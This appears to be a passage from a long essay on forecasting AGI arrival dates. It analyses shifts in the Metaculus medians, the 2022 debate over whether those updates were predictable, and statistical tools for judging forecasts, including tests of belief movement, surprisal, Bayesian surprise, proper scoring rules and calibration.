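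A risk with a deadline follows the same pattern over years. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening in each of the next 25 years and can't happen after that. The total risk today is 22.2%. After one safe year it is 21.4%, so the forecaster has a 99% chance of lowering her estimate by 0.8 points and a 1% chance of raising it by 77.8 points, which makes her expected change zero. Her original forecast implies a 79% chance that she will make 24 small cuts in a row, though people may take such a record as a sign that she was an alarmist at the beginning.

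The pattern reverses if safety depends on an event that might not happen. Suppose a forecaster is certain that AGI would be catastrophic but thinks AI research could stall permanently at any of five stages before it, with a 20% chance at each. Her estimate of the risk starts at 33% and rises to 41%, 51%, 64% and 80% as AI passes the first four stages, while a stall at any stage would drop it to zero. She originally gave AI only a 41% chance of passing all four.

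### "Weakly general AI" stays two years away

The Metaculus forecasting question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) provides a real example of a receding median, with forecasts from about 1,800 people. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, the published community prediction is a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. The waits in the table are calculated from the dates.

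| Date of the forecast | Median date of arrival | Wait in months |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 21.5 |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 19.6 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 23.6 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24.1 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 24.9 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10.3 |

In the 11 months between 31 August 2025 and 26 July 2026, the median date moved about 16 months later. A constant hazard would account for 11 of those 16 months, which leaves about five to explain.

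The size of that remainder depends a lot on the starting point. Measured from Metaculus's July 2025 forecast, it is only about three and a half months. Around the beginning of 2025, Metaculus's median was 11 December 2026, also about two years away. Over that longer period, the median date moved later by almost exactly as much time as had passed.

Most of the five months appeared between 31 August and 30 October 2025, when the median moved six months later in two months. The change may have been sudden. On 20 October, a box on the page of a companion question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), still showed this question's median as 9 May 2027. Ten days later, this question's own page showed 17 October 2027. But the box may have been out of date.

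New evidence about AI could have caused the shift. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, an article from the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, describes a swing in opinion in the second half of 2025. Forecasts had shortened after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and then became longer than they had been before those models. The timing fits this explanation, although the Metaculus median had barely moved between July and late August.

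The median may also have moved because the set of forecasts being counted changed. Many users don't update their forecasts every month, and an old forecast may still give a lot of probability to dates that have passed. If those forecasts drop out, the median moves later. In June 2025, Metaculus announced changes to how it automatically withdraws predictions. Those changes could have contributed, but the announcement came well before the shift, and nothing shows that they caused it.

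The resolution criteria may matter too. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a play-money betting market, opened when the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025. One trader bet on "no" because the Metaculus question requires a single unified system that can handle the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Someone has to build or choose such a system, test it and announce the result, and AI companies may see little reason to do so. Metaculus follows its written criteria whenever possible, so impressive results elsewhere won't settle the question. If AI improves quickly but nobody announces a qualifying system, forecasters could reasonably move their dates later.

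These explanations all assume that five months need explaining, which is true only if the hazard was constant. The August 2025 forecast had a falling hazard. It put the 25th percentile at 9 January 2026, the median about 15 months later, and the 75th percentile another 38 months after that. With a constant hazard, the last gap would have been about 26 months.

Assuming the probability in that forecast was spread evenly between the quartiles, about 36% of it lay in the past by 26 July 2026. The old 68th percentile, which fell in the middle of 2029, should then have become the new median. The passing of time alone should therefore have moved the median by about 27 months. It moved only 16 months, so the forecasters may have seen evidence for earlier dates.

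That reading is also too simple, because the forecast may have put some probability on dates before August 2025. If that share was a fifth, removing it at the start would have put the median in July 2028, and the expected move by July 2026 would have been only about 12 months. The published quartiles aren't enough to tell which reading is right, so the 16-month shift is poor evidence that the forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI progress.

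The next change is much easier to interpret. By 26 October 2026, the Metaculus median had moved to 3 September 2027, almost a year earlier than the median three months before. The passage of time without news can only move a median later, whatever the shape of the hazard. A constant hazard would have put the median in late November 2028, so something had moved it about 15 months earlier than that.

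The median for the companion question, which asks about a more demanding kind of general AI, also moved earlier, from February 2033 when Metaculus listed it in June to 8 November 2030 in October. The cause is therefore more likely to be news about AI in general than a quirk in one question's criteria. Todd (2026) argues in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had advanced faster over the previous 18 months than almost all forecasters expected, which would be a good reason for them to bring their dates forward.

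The new median may also be too early. The October forecast put its 25th percentile at 23 September 2026, a month before the forecast was made, so more than a quarter of the probability was on days that had already passed. Some of that probability may come from old forecasts that nobody had revised. Some may come from people who think a system already meets the criteria and that Metaculus will eventually recognise it, in which case it belongs there. But if no qualifying system exists yet, the past dates are ruled out and the median moves to the old 64th percentile, in about November 2028, which is two years away again.

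## When do repeated revisions show that forecasters ignored what they should have expected?

In the spring of 2022, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI twice moved several years earlier in about a month. Eliezer Yudkowsky said the news behind these changes hadn't changed his own view and that the forecasters' updates were predictable. If he was right, they had made a mistake, because a forecaster who can tell that her probability will rise on average should raise it now. But people can easily call an update predictable after it has happened, and that claim is hard to check.

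### Two jumps in about a month

*6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) reported on 12 April that the median forecast on Metaculus's AGI question had moved six years earlier, to 2036. By 18 April it was 2033, according to the blog post *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), which described this as the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history.

The drop followed three AI results. DALL-E 2 produced impressive art, PaLM was a powerful new language model, and the Chinchilla paper suggested that developers could get better models from the same amount of computing power. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* still found the size of the drop odd. The drop cut the remaining wait from about 20 years to about 10, even though the previous decade had seen four or five developments that seemed just as exciting.

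Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter the same day about watching other people "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions", and wondered whether it would be saner for Metaculus to forecast what its own forecast would be in three years. He later described the April change as about five years, less than either of the two posts implies.

On 12 May, Google's AI company DeepMind announced Gato. Its paper, *A Generalist Agent*, describes a single neural network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm, using the same weights (the numbers a network learns in training) for every task. This mattered for the Metaculus question, which requires one system that can hold a convincing conversation, do well on a school exam and play a video game. Yudkowsky said the median then moved by about as much again, which would put it around 2028. He tweeted that he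 "didn't update off this" and that people could have reached the same conclusion earlier without any new input.

Some of the April change may have come from new people joining the question. A commenter on Leong's post noticed that the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 in a month. If all 70 newcomers gave dates earlier than the median, the new median would be at about the 38th percentile of the original group's dates. That could be years earlier than the old median, even if none of the original 284 had changed their minds. The extra weight that Metaculus gives to recent forecasts would make the effect larger.

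Yudkowsky himself may have contributed to the revisions he was observing. Early that April, he had published an essay saying that he now expected AI to kill everyone, probably fairly soon. Many of Metaculus's AI forecasters read the forum where it appeared, and *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* raised concerns about a possible information cascade, in which people become more confident because others around them have.

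### Was Gato news?

The post *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) brought the dispute to a wider audience. Jotto999, a Metaculus forecaster, thought Yudkowsky was taking credit he hadn't earned. Kokotajlo replied that Yudkowsky seemed right about Gato, because it only combined components that other researchers had published over the previous few years, and anyone following the field should therefore have moved their forecast earlier.

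David Johnston, who had a forecast on the question, answered that Gato had removed his doubt that anyone would bother to make a single system that could both handle language and play games. He already expected AI to learn to do each separately, but the question might have stayed open long after that if nobody combined them. His median had been 2034 when the community's was 2042, and he moved it to 2026 because of Gato.

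A change that large can be reasonable even if Gato is not evidence about how fast AI is improving. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that companies will soon start building systems that combine these skills. She gives the milestone a 45% chance of arriving by 2026 if they do and a 5% chance if they don't. Her overall probability is 25%, the same as the Metaculus community's for 2026 that April, according to a reply to the forum question *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*. When Gato appears, her probability rises to 45%, so her median moves to not much later than 2026.

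Kokotajlo's objection applies if she should have been much surer that someone would build such a system. If she had thought it 90% likely, the cap on how far expected news can move a forecast would have kept her probability at 28% or below. It could have risen further if the system arrived much sooner than she expected, because the early date would itself be news. So Kokotajlo and Johnston disagree mainly about how likely something like Gato was beforehand.

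The published components showed that a company could build a combined system, but they don't resolve Johnston's doubt about whether one would want to. A machine-learning practitioner wrote in *gato as the dawn of early agi* that Gato offered a way to do things people could already do just as well, but with an extra step. He meant this as a criticism, but it also explains why a well-informed person might have expected nobody to build it.

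Johnston's defence covers only questions that require a single system. It doesn't justify moving a forecast of when AI will transform the economy, because that hardly depends on whether one network or five do the work. It also doesn't explain the April drop, which came before Gato. His account describes one forecaster's reasoning, but the median depended on hundreds of people, some of whom, like Johnston, say they partly defer to the community.

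### A prediction that nobody could score

Jotto999 compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession, won't say when it will come, and takes credit whenever the market falls. To count as a track record, he argued, forecasts must be recorded in advance, be clear enough that people agree on whether the event happened, include probabilities, and be numerous enough to rule out luck. Yudkowsky had given no distribution for the Metaculus question, so nobody could tell whether his would have scored better. The closest thing to a date that Jotto999 quotes is Yudkowsky's remark that his own behaviour seemed to imply a median for AGI "well before 2050". The Metaculus medians were also earlier than 2050, both before and after the jumps.

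Kokotajlo thought it was unfair of the post to say that Yudkowsky had claimed to have a great forecasting record, since he had not literally done so, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". But Kokotajlo said that outsiders who don't know the AI literature could reasonably defer to Metaculus rather than to Yudkowsky or himself.

Yudkowsky replied that he had made a successful prediction. His April tweet implied that the Metaculus median would move again within three years, and it moved within a month. Another commenter, Eli Tyre, pointed out that if the median had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said that he was only asking a question.

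A commenter called artifex made a more quantitative objection. He gave an 80% chance that the median on Metaculus's other question, about general AI, would become five years earlier at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would become five years later at some point in the same period. These predictions are compatible if the median is volatile, and together they imply at least a 65% chance that both changes would happen.

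By the time artifex returned to the thread, the median had moved about seven years later and then more than five years earlier. It was 28 June 2036 at one point in July 2022, 30 July 2043 in September, and 13 March 2038 when he wrote his follow-up. He didn't think predicting both moves showed much skill on his part, and he thought Yudkowsky deserved no more credit for predicting only one of them.

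His 80% shows roughly how little credit that is. Suppose a reader thinks Yudkowsky and the Metaculus forecasters are equally likely to understand AI timelines better. Even if Yudkowsky had been certain of another five-year shortening within three years, and the Metaculus forecasters had given it 80%, seeing it happen should raise the reader's probability that Yudkowsky understands timelines better from 50% to only 56%. A shortening within a month would be stronger evidence, but he had not predicted that.

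The median kept moving in Yudkowsky's direction for a while. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) reported in March 2023 that the median for weakly general AI was a little over two years away, in the middle of 2025. The question was still open in October 2026. The forecasters of April 2022 may have been too slow to bring their dates forward, but those who later moved them to 2025 went too far.

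### How much should a probability move?

Forecasters may revise often because they react too little to each piece of news and need several more revisions in the same direction to catch up, or because they react too much and have to move back. Yudkowsky accused Metaculus of reacting too little. But its median went from 2032 in August 2020 to 2047 in October 2021 and back to 2033 in April 2022, which looks more like reacting too much.

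The rule that compares squared movement with the fall in uncertainty can detect either mistake. It comes from Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. If a forecaster's probability for an event changes from p to q, simple algebra gives:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The left side is the squared movement minus the fall in uncertainty. A rational forecaster's next probability averages p, so p − q averages zero, and so does the right side. Her squared movement therefore equals, on average, the fall in her uncertainty. The same holds for every later revision. Her uncertainty is zero once she knows the outcome, so her squared changes must add up, on average, to her initial uncertainty, p(1 − p).

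Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and forecasts whether both will be heads. She starts at 1/4, so her initial uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4, or 3/16. The four sequences are equally likely:

| Tosses | Her probability of two heads | Total squared movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/4 → 1/2 → 1 | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 1/4 → 1/2 → 0 | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
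| Tails, heads | 1/4 → 0 → 0 | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 1/4 → 0 → 0 | 1/16 |

The last column averages 3/16, as the rule requires, although no single sequence produces exactly that amount. The rule applies only to the average across many questions, so a rational forecaster may move more or less than that on any one of them.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to almost 600,000 forecasts that 3,408 volunteers made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' probabilities moved about 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Those who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half. Random errors in reporting probabilities would have to be implausibly large to explain the excess.

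The study rewarded volunteers for taking part, not for accuracy. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair, where people lose money if they are wrong, moved only about 5% too much during sports matches, and most of that excess disappeared when the researchers removed very small bets. A Metaculus median combines many people's forecasts, as a market price does, but without money at stake, so it is hard to say whether it should move more like the volunteers' forecasts or Betfair's prices.

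### What the test can't detect

A forecaster who overlooks evidence can still pass the test. If she never reads a paper, her probabilities look like those of a rational person who had no access to it. If she learns its contents a year later and responds sensibly, they look like those of a rational person who got access a year late. The test therefore can't be used to check Kokotajlo's complaint that people should have changed their forecasts when the components of Gato came out, because that requires judging which papers a competent forecaster ought to have read.

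The test also can't show that a single forecast moved too little. When a risk has a deadline, forecasters should lower their estimate of it slightly after each safe year, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that the total squared movement in such a series can be arbitrarily close to zero. So a median that moves slowly in one direction for years doesn't by itself show that forecasters are updating too slowly.

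A single forecast can show too much movement, but only if the movement is extreme. For an event that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that the squared changes in a rational forecaster's probability have less than a 5% chance of adding up to more than about 2.07. Thirteen swings between 30% and 70% would exceed that total. Their calculations suggest that the true limit is nearer 1.3, which nine such swings would exceed.

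The swings on Metaculus were far smaller than that. Suppose the community gave weakly general AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 in August 2020, 25% in October 2021, 50% in April 2022 and 65% after Gato. (The 25% and 65% are guesses based on the medians.) The squared changes add up to about 0.15, while uncertainty fell by only 0.02. That is a large gap, but the squared changes in a rational forecast that starts at 50% should add up to 0.25 on average by the time the outcome is known. Smaller moves in between would add to the Metaculus total, but it would take a great many of them to reach 1.3.

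### Why dates are harder to judge than probabilities

All these limits depend on probabilities lying between 0 and 1, whereas dates have no such fixed range. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if someone publishes only the expected value of a quantity, any series of revisions, however erratic, could be very likely for a rational forecaster.

If a quantity can only be 0 or 1, it would be extraordinary for its expected value to jump between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times. But if the quantity could turn out to be ten billion or minus ten billion, those jumps could be normal. Each small jump one way balances a tiny chance of an enormous change the other way, so the average change is still zero.

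Judging whether a forecaster has revised too much requires knowing the variance of her distribution over dates, which is the average squared distance between the possible dates and their mean. If she is rational, the expected sum of the squared changes in her mean equals the expected fall in her variance. If her standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is five years, her variance is 25, and a single five-year change in her mean accounts for all the movement she should expect before the milestone arrives. If it is 20 years, her variance is 400, and she should expect movement equivalent to 16 such changes.

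The Metaculus distributions were wide enough to allow many revisions. The reply to *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* gave the quartiles for general AI on 20 April 2022 as 2032, 2045 and 2067. A bell curve with the same 35-year gap between its first and third quartiles would have a standard deviation of about 26 years, which would allow around 27 revisions of five years each. The real distribution has a longer tail and would allow more.

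This comparison is only approximate because the rule applies to means and Metaculus publishes medians. No similar rule links the movement of a median to the variance. A median date also tends to move later as time passes without the milestone being reached, and a small change in probability can move it a long way if the distribution puts little probability on nearby dates.

A change in the median is better read as a change in probability. In April 2022 the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI had its 25th percentile in 2026 and its median in 2033. That is 25 points of probability over seven years, or about 3.6 points a year. For the median to move five years earlier, the probability of arrival by 2028 had to rise by roughly 18 points. This is a big update for a month, but much less dramatic than "five years" sounds. If another forecaster had spread all her probability evenly over 2031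 to 2035, the same change would have moved her median to 2028, a year she had considered impossible.

A published series of medians is therefore not enough to show that forecasters are changing their minds irrationally. Readers need each median's interval or, preferably, the probability that forecasters gave to the same date each time.

### When revisions keep going the same way

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a more direct test of Yudkowsky's complaint in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987). He checked whether one revision to a forecast of an event helps to predict the next revision, which it shouldn't if the forecaster has used all the information she has. He found that revisions tended to go in the same direction as earlier ones, and concluded that forecasters were holding on to their old views for too long.

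The two Metaculus jumps fit this pattern, but two revisions in the same direction are weak evidence. If the direction of each revision were a coin toss, the two would match half the time. The general AI question shows the opposite pattern, moving from 2045 in April 2022 to 2036 in July, 2043 in September and 2038 later. This is also weak evidence, because artifex chose the last three figures to show a swing. A proper version of Nordhaus's test would use every revision and track probabilities for a fixed date, so that the normal drift of the median doesn't look like a mistake.

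It would also need a lot of forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who reacted slightly too little to news. With 100 separate series of forecasts, a test of whether each revision predicted the next detected the mistake only 14% of the time, while their own test detected it 63% of the time. They note that a simpler test would be better at detecting a bias towards a particular outcome. It checks whether probabilities move towards that outcome on average. Yudkowsky alleged this kind of bias, because he thought the forecasters would keep having to move towards earlier dates.

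Forecasters can clearly and repeatedly revise in one direction even when they have made good use of the information they had. *Learning About the Long Run* (2024), by Leland Farmer, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson, shows that rational economic forecasters can make errors that look predictable in hindsight when they are slowly learning about a long-run trend. The forecasters had to estimate the trend from noisy data as they went, whereas people looking back already know how it turned out.

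For example, suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI progress is fast. A striking result is certain to appear each year if progress is fast, and has a two-in-three chance of appearing each year if it is slow. If one appears in each of the next four years, her probability of fast progress should rise from 20% to 27%, 36%, 46% and then 56%.

Every revision goes the same way if we look only at the case in which progress is fast, but that doesn't show that she should have seen them coming. When she started, the chance of four striking results in a row was only 36%. In the other 64% of cases, at least one year would have passed without a striking result, and her probability would have dropped to zero.

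Revisions to AI forecasts are especially unlikely to be independent, because the forecasts are all about the same technology in the same world. If a thousand people move their dates earlier after the same paper, that isn't a thousand separate pieces of evidence that they had been too slow. A single surprise about the underlying trend could have made forecasts of many milestones too late. But this defence of the forecasters becomes less convincing each time they see the trend continue and still fail to allow for it, and it doesn't explain a median that swings back and forth.

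### What would settle the Metaculus case

Answering this question first requires a daily record of the probability that the community gave to the milestone arriving by a few fixed dates, such as the end of 2030. This record would show how much the forecast moved and distinguish a reaction to news from the ordinary drift of a median.

The second is a record of each user's forecasts and when they made them. With this, one could follow the 284 people who had made forecasts before April 2022 and see whether they changed their minds or newcomers shifted the community median. One could also see whether people revised their forecasts right after a paper came out or only after the median had changed.

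It would also help to know what forecasters expected beforehand. If in April they had given a probability that somebody would soon build a system like Gato, and said what they would believe if it happened, anyone could check whether their beliefs in May matched. This would settle most of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Johnston. But forecasters rarely write these expectations down, and nobody can reliably reconstruct them after seeing the result.

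Showing a general bias would require many resolved questions on different subjects and from different years, so that a single surprise about AI couldn't account for the result. Any bias might still be due to lack of effort. In the same thread, artifex agreed that Metaculus medians contain plenty of inconsistencies and sometimes move predictably. He said this was because unpaid volunteers have thousands of questions to keep up to date, and argued that spotting such errors doesn't make someone a better forecaster.

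To find out whether Yudkowsky would have forecast better than the Metaculus community, we would need his own distribution from April 2022. Jotto999 pointed out that he could have made one in moments by dragging the sliders on the question's page and posting a screenshot. Without it, the Metaculus data might show that the community moved too slowly or too much, but not that he would have done better.

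## How can the surprise of an event be measured against the forecast?

When an AI milestone arrives, or a date passes without it, a reader can look up the probability that a published forecast gave to that outcome, or the percentile at which it fell. The reader can then check how likely the same event was according to other forecasters or other theories of AI progress. Only that comparison shows how much anyone should revise their views, but people often skip it and revise according to how startled they feel.

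### Percentile and surprisal

The *percentile of an outcome* is the probability the forecaster had given to the milestone arriving by the date it did. Statisticians call it the probability integral transform. In early 2026 Kokotajlo gave AI that matches top experts a 63% chance of arriving by January 2033. If it arrives that month, the outcome is at the 63rd percentile of his forecast, which is unremarkable. An arrival at the 97th percentile would be more surprising, since he gave only a 3% chance to dates that late or later.

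*Surprisal* measures how improbable an event was. It is the negative logarithm, base 2, of the event's probability, and its unit is the bit. One bit is as surprising as a fair coin landing heads, and each extra bit halves the probability. These are the surprisals for some possible outcomes of Kokotajlo's forecast:

| Outcome | His probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival by the end of 2028 | 27% | 1.89 bits |
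| No arrival by the end of 2028 | 73% | 0.45 bits |
| No arrival by January 2033 | 37% | 1.43 bits |
| No arrival by January 2037 | 24% | 2.06 bits |

The most likely single year in his forecast is 2028, but if it ends without the milestone, his surprisal should be 0.45 bits, less than half that of a coin landing heads. Before the outcome is known, he should expect a surprisal of 0.27 × 1.89 + 0.73 × 0.45, or 0.84 bits, so a 2028 without the milestone would surprise him less than he expects on average. A wait until January 2037 would surprise him only slightly more than an arrival by the end of 2028.

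Surprisal also depends on how precisely someone describes the event. Kokotajlo gives 2030 about an 11% chance, so an arrival that year would carry 3.2 bits. An arrival in a particular month of 2030 would carry about 6.8 bits, and an arrival on a particular day nearly 12. Every exact date is improbable, so the percentile better shows whether an arrival was unusually early or late.

### An improbable event that should change nothing

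*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 mathematical definitions of surprise. Its opening example is someone who expects a warm morning because of the weather forecast, opens the curtains and sees snow. This person could be surprised because the snow was improbable, which surprisal measures, or because they now have to trust the forecast less, a change in belief that Bayesian surprise measures.

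The usual measure of that change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each theory the forecaster is considering, she divides its new probability by its old one, takes the logarithm, and multiplies by the new probability. Then she adds up the results:

Bayesian surprise = Σ new probability × log₂(new probability / old probability)

(As *Human Perception of Surprise* (2018) notes, some researchers swap the old and new probabilities. That version becomes infinite whenever the news rules a theory out.)

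Suppose a forecaster thinks theories A and B are equally likely, and one of these events happens:

| Chance under A | Chance under B | Surprisal | Probability of A afterwards | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 4.32 bits | 50% | 0 bits |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 4.32 bits | 99% | 0.92 bits |
| 95% | 5% | 1 bit | 95% | 0.71 bits |

The events in the top two rows are equally improbable, at 5% overall, but only the one in the second row should change her mind. The event in the top row could be two AI companies happening to release models on the same day, which is more surprising than four heads in a row. The event in the bottom row was as likely as not to happen, yet it should almost settle the question.

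Bayesian surprise never exceeds surprisal. The difference between them is the surprise that would have remained, on average, if she had already known which theory was true. In the top row, the difference is the full 4.32 bits of surprisal.

The zero in the top row assumes that either A or B is true. One event with a 5% chance under both is probably a coincidence. Three independent events like that had only a 1 in 8,000 chance of all happening, so she should start to suspect that some theory C is true instead. Bayesian surprise would still be zero, because it compares only the theories she already has. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) describes a related weakness. As evidence accumulates, each new observation moves beliefs less, so Bayesian surprise can miss a rare but important anomaly. High surprisal with no Bayesian surprise is therefore a reason to check whether the list of theories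 is incomplete, even if the forecast doesn't change.

### Comparing two forecasters

Kokotajlo gave the milestone a 27% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Suppose a rival gave it 5%. If it arrives by then, the evidence favours Kokotajlo by a *likelihood ratio* of 27 to 5, or 5.4 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the rival by 95 to 73, or 1.3 to 1.

A reader who starts out thinking the two forecasters are equally likely to be right should give Kokotajlo an 84% chance of being right after an arrival, and 43% if 2028 passes without one. A year without an arrival is only weak evidence against him, and it would take six or seven independent outcomes like it to cancel the evidence from a single arrival.

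The logarithm of the likelihood ratio gives the strength of the evidence in bits, and its average is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence (*Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers*, 2019). One such question yields an average of 0.38 bits in Kokotajlo's favour if 27% is the right probability, and an average of 0.24 bits in the rival's favour if 5% is right. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 11 independent questions like this in the first case and 18 in the second.

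A perfect forecast often scores worse than a bad one on a single outcome. In a forum comment about Metaculus's record on AI questions, Peter Muehlbacher gives the example of forecasting the sum of two dice. The perfect forecast assigns each total its true probability, while a naive one assigns all 11 totals the same probability. The naive forecast assigns a higher probability to the actual total whenever that total is 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 or 12, which happens a third of the time.

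### Scoring a whole distribution

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is *proper* if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of an obvious rule that is not proper. A forecaster's score is the probability she gave to what happened, and the question is whether a die will land on six. If she honestly answers 17%, she averages 0.72. If she answers 5%, she averages 0.80, so the rule rewards her for exaggerating.

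*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the two proper rules that forecasters use most often for dates. The *logarithmic score* is the surprisal of the exact date, calculated from the probability per year at that date instead of an ordinary probability. Using months instead of years would add the same amount to everyone's score, so the difference between two forecasters' scores would stay the same. That difference equals the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them.

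The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) uses the whole curve of cumulative probability. A forecaster with perfect foresight would have a curve that stays at 0 until the arrival date and then jumps to 1. The CRPS takes the gap between the real curve and this ideal one at each date, squares it, and adds up the squares over time:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the event arrives by date x, y is the actual arrival date, and the term in braces is 1 from the arrival date onwards and 0 before it. The result is in years, and lower is better. A forecaster who names one date with certainty gets a CRPS equal to the number of years she missed by.

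For example, one forecaster spreads her probability evenly over the ten years from the start of 2027 to the start of 2037. Another spreads his evenly over 2031 and 2032. Both have a median at the start of 2032.

| Arrival | Wide forecast, log score | Narrow forecast, log score | Wide forecast, CRPS | Narrow forecast, CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2032 | 3.3 bits | 1 bit | 0.83 years | 0.17 years |
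| Start of 2034 | 3.3 bits | Infinite | 1.23 years | 1.67 years |

An arrival at the start of 2032 falls at the 50th percentile of both the narrow and the wide forecast, but the narrow one deserves the better score because it concentrated more probability around the correct date. If the milestone arrives two years later, the narrow forecast gets the worst possible logarithmic score because it gave that date zero probability. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) penalizes it less severely because that score takes into account how close the forecast was.

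Proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that this remains true even with infinite data. The logarithmic score suits someone who wants to punish false certainty, while the CRPS suits someone who cares whether a forecast missed by one year or ten. Metaculus uses the logarithmic score but adds a small amount of probability to every date in a question's range, so that no score becomes infinite. If the date falls outside that range, Metaculus scores the forecast as a yes-or-no question.

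The CRPS also requires a finite mean, so it can't score a forecast that gives any probability to "never". The simplest solution is to choose a final date, such as 2050, and ignore differences beyond it.

### Scoring "not yet"

Most AI milestones that people argue about haven't arrived, so nobody knows their dates. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They know only that those patients will die sometime after the study ends. Statisticians call this *right censoring*, and the methods they developed for it also work for forecasts.

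*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating the forecast in the same way as the data. If a reader checks at the end of 2028, all later dates become a single outcome, "later". If the milestone hasn't arrived by then, a forecaster's logarithmic score is the surprisal of "later", which is 0.45 bits for Kokotajlo and 0.07 bits for the rival.

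If the event hasn't happened by the check date, the CRPS penalizes a forecaster for the probability placed before that date. If Kokotajlo's 27% built up steadily over the three years from the start of 2026, his penalty would be about 0.07 years, or 27 days. The rival's penalty for 5% would be about one day.

*Countdown Regression* (2018) proposed an earlier version of the CRPS for censored data and described it as proper, but Jonkers and colleagues report that later research found that it isn't always proper. That version used the full CRPS if the event had happened by the check date, and otherwise counted only the probability given to dates before then. A forecaster who gave some probability to distant dates therefore lost points if the event came early, with no compensating gain if it came late. She could improve her expected score by claiming that the milestone, if it hadn't arrived by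 the check date, was sure to arrive soon after. Jonkers and colleagues remove this incentive by stopping the sum at the check date in both cases.

The reader must also choose the check date without regard to the outcome. Metaculus gives the example of a question about whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the end. If Metaculus averaged scores only over the time before the question resolved, users could gain by forecasting nearly 100% early and lowering their forecasts later. So it averages scores through the planned closing date and counts the days after an early "yes" as zero.

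An interim score can't distinguish forecasts that differ only after the check date. Two people who gave the milestone a 27% chance of happening by the end of 2028 get the same score on that date, even if their medians are 2030 and 2060. Someone who said the milestone would never happen gets a perfect score at every check as long as it hasn't happened.

### How many outcomes test a forecaster

A forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right will still see, on average, one outcome in ten fall outside her 90% intervals, so a single miss is a poor reason to dismiss her. Over 20 independent outcomes, she should expect about two misses and has a 96% chance of no more than four.

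Five or more misses would be suspicious, but four or fewer would be only weak evidence that the intervals are sound, because a forecaster whose "90%" intervals contain only 80% of outcomes has a 63% chance of missing that few. A reader would need about 70 independent outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting such a forecaster, with only a 5% chance of wrongly suspecting one whose intervals are sound.

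AI milestones aren't independent, since one surprise about the pace of progress can make many dates wrong at once. A forecaster should still expect two misses in 20, but misses will tend to cluster, so she might see a long run of successes or a dozen misses at once. If the correlation between any two misses is 0.3, 20 outcomes give about as much information on her miss rate as three independent ones. Metaculus typically changes a question's weight in a tournament if it is highly correlated with other questions there.

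The percentiles contain more information than a count of misses. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) explains that an ideal forecaster's percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If a forecaster's percentiles cluster near 0, milestones are arriving earlier than she expects. If they cluster near both 0 and 100, her intervals are too narrow.

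But an even spread doesn't prove that her forecasts are good. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes and four forecasters, only one of whom was ideal. Another ignored all current information and gave the same long-run distribution every time. A third handed each forecast to one of three students at random. One student always guessed too high, one always guessed too low, and one was too unsure. The percentiles looked almost perfectly even for all four forecasters, because the faults cancelled out over many outcomes.

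So Gneiting and colleagues recommend looking for the narrowest forecasts among those that are well calibrated. Both proper scores favour such forecasts automatically, since they reward a forecaster for concentrating her probability near what happens and penalise her for concentrating it elsewhere.

### Why people misjudge how surprising an event was

Once people know what happened, they tend to think it was more likely than it seemed beforehand, which is called *hindsight bias*. Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, reports the classic experiments, first published in 1975. Students in Israel read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the true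 one, with a different outcome for each group.

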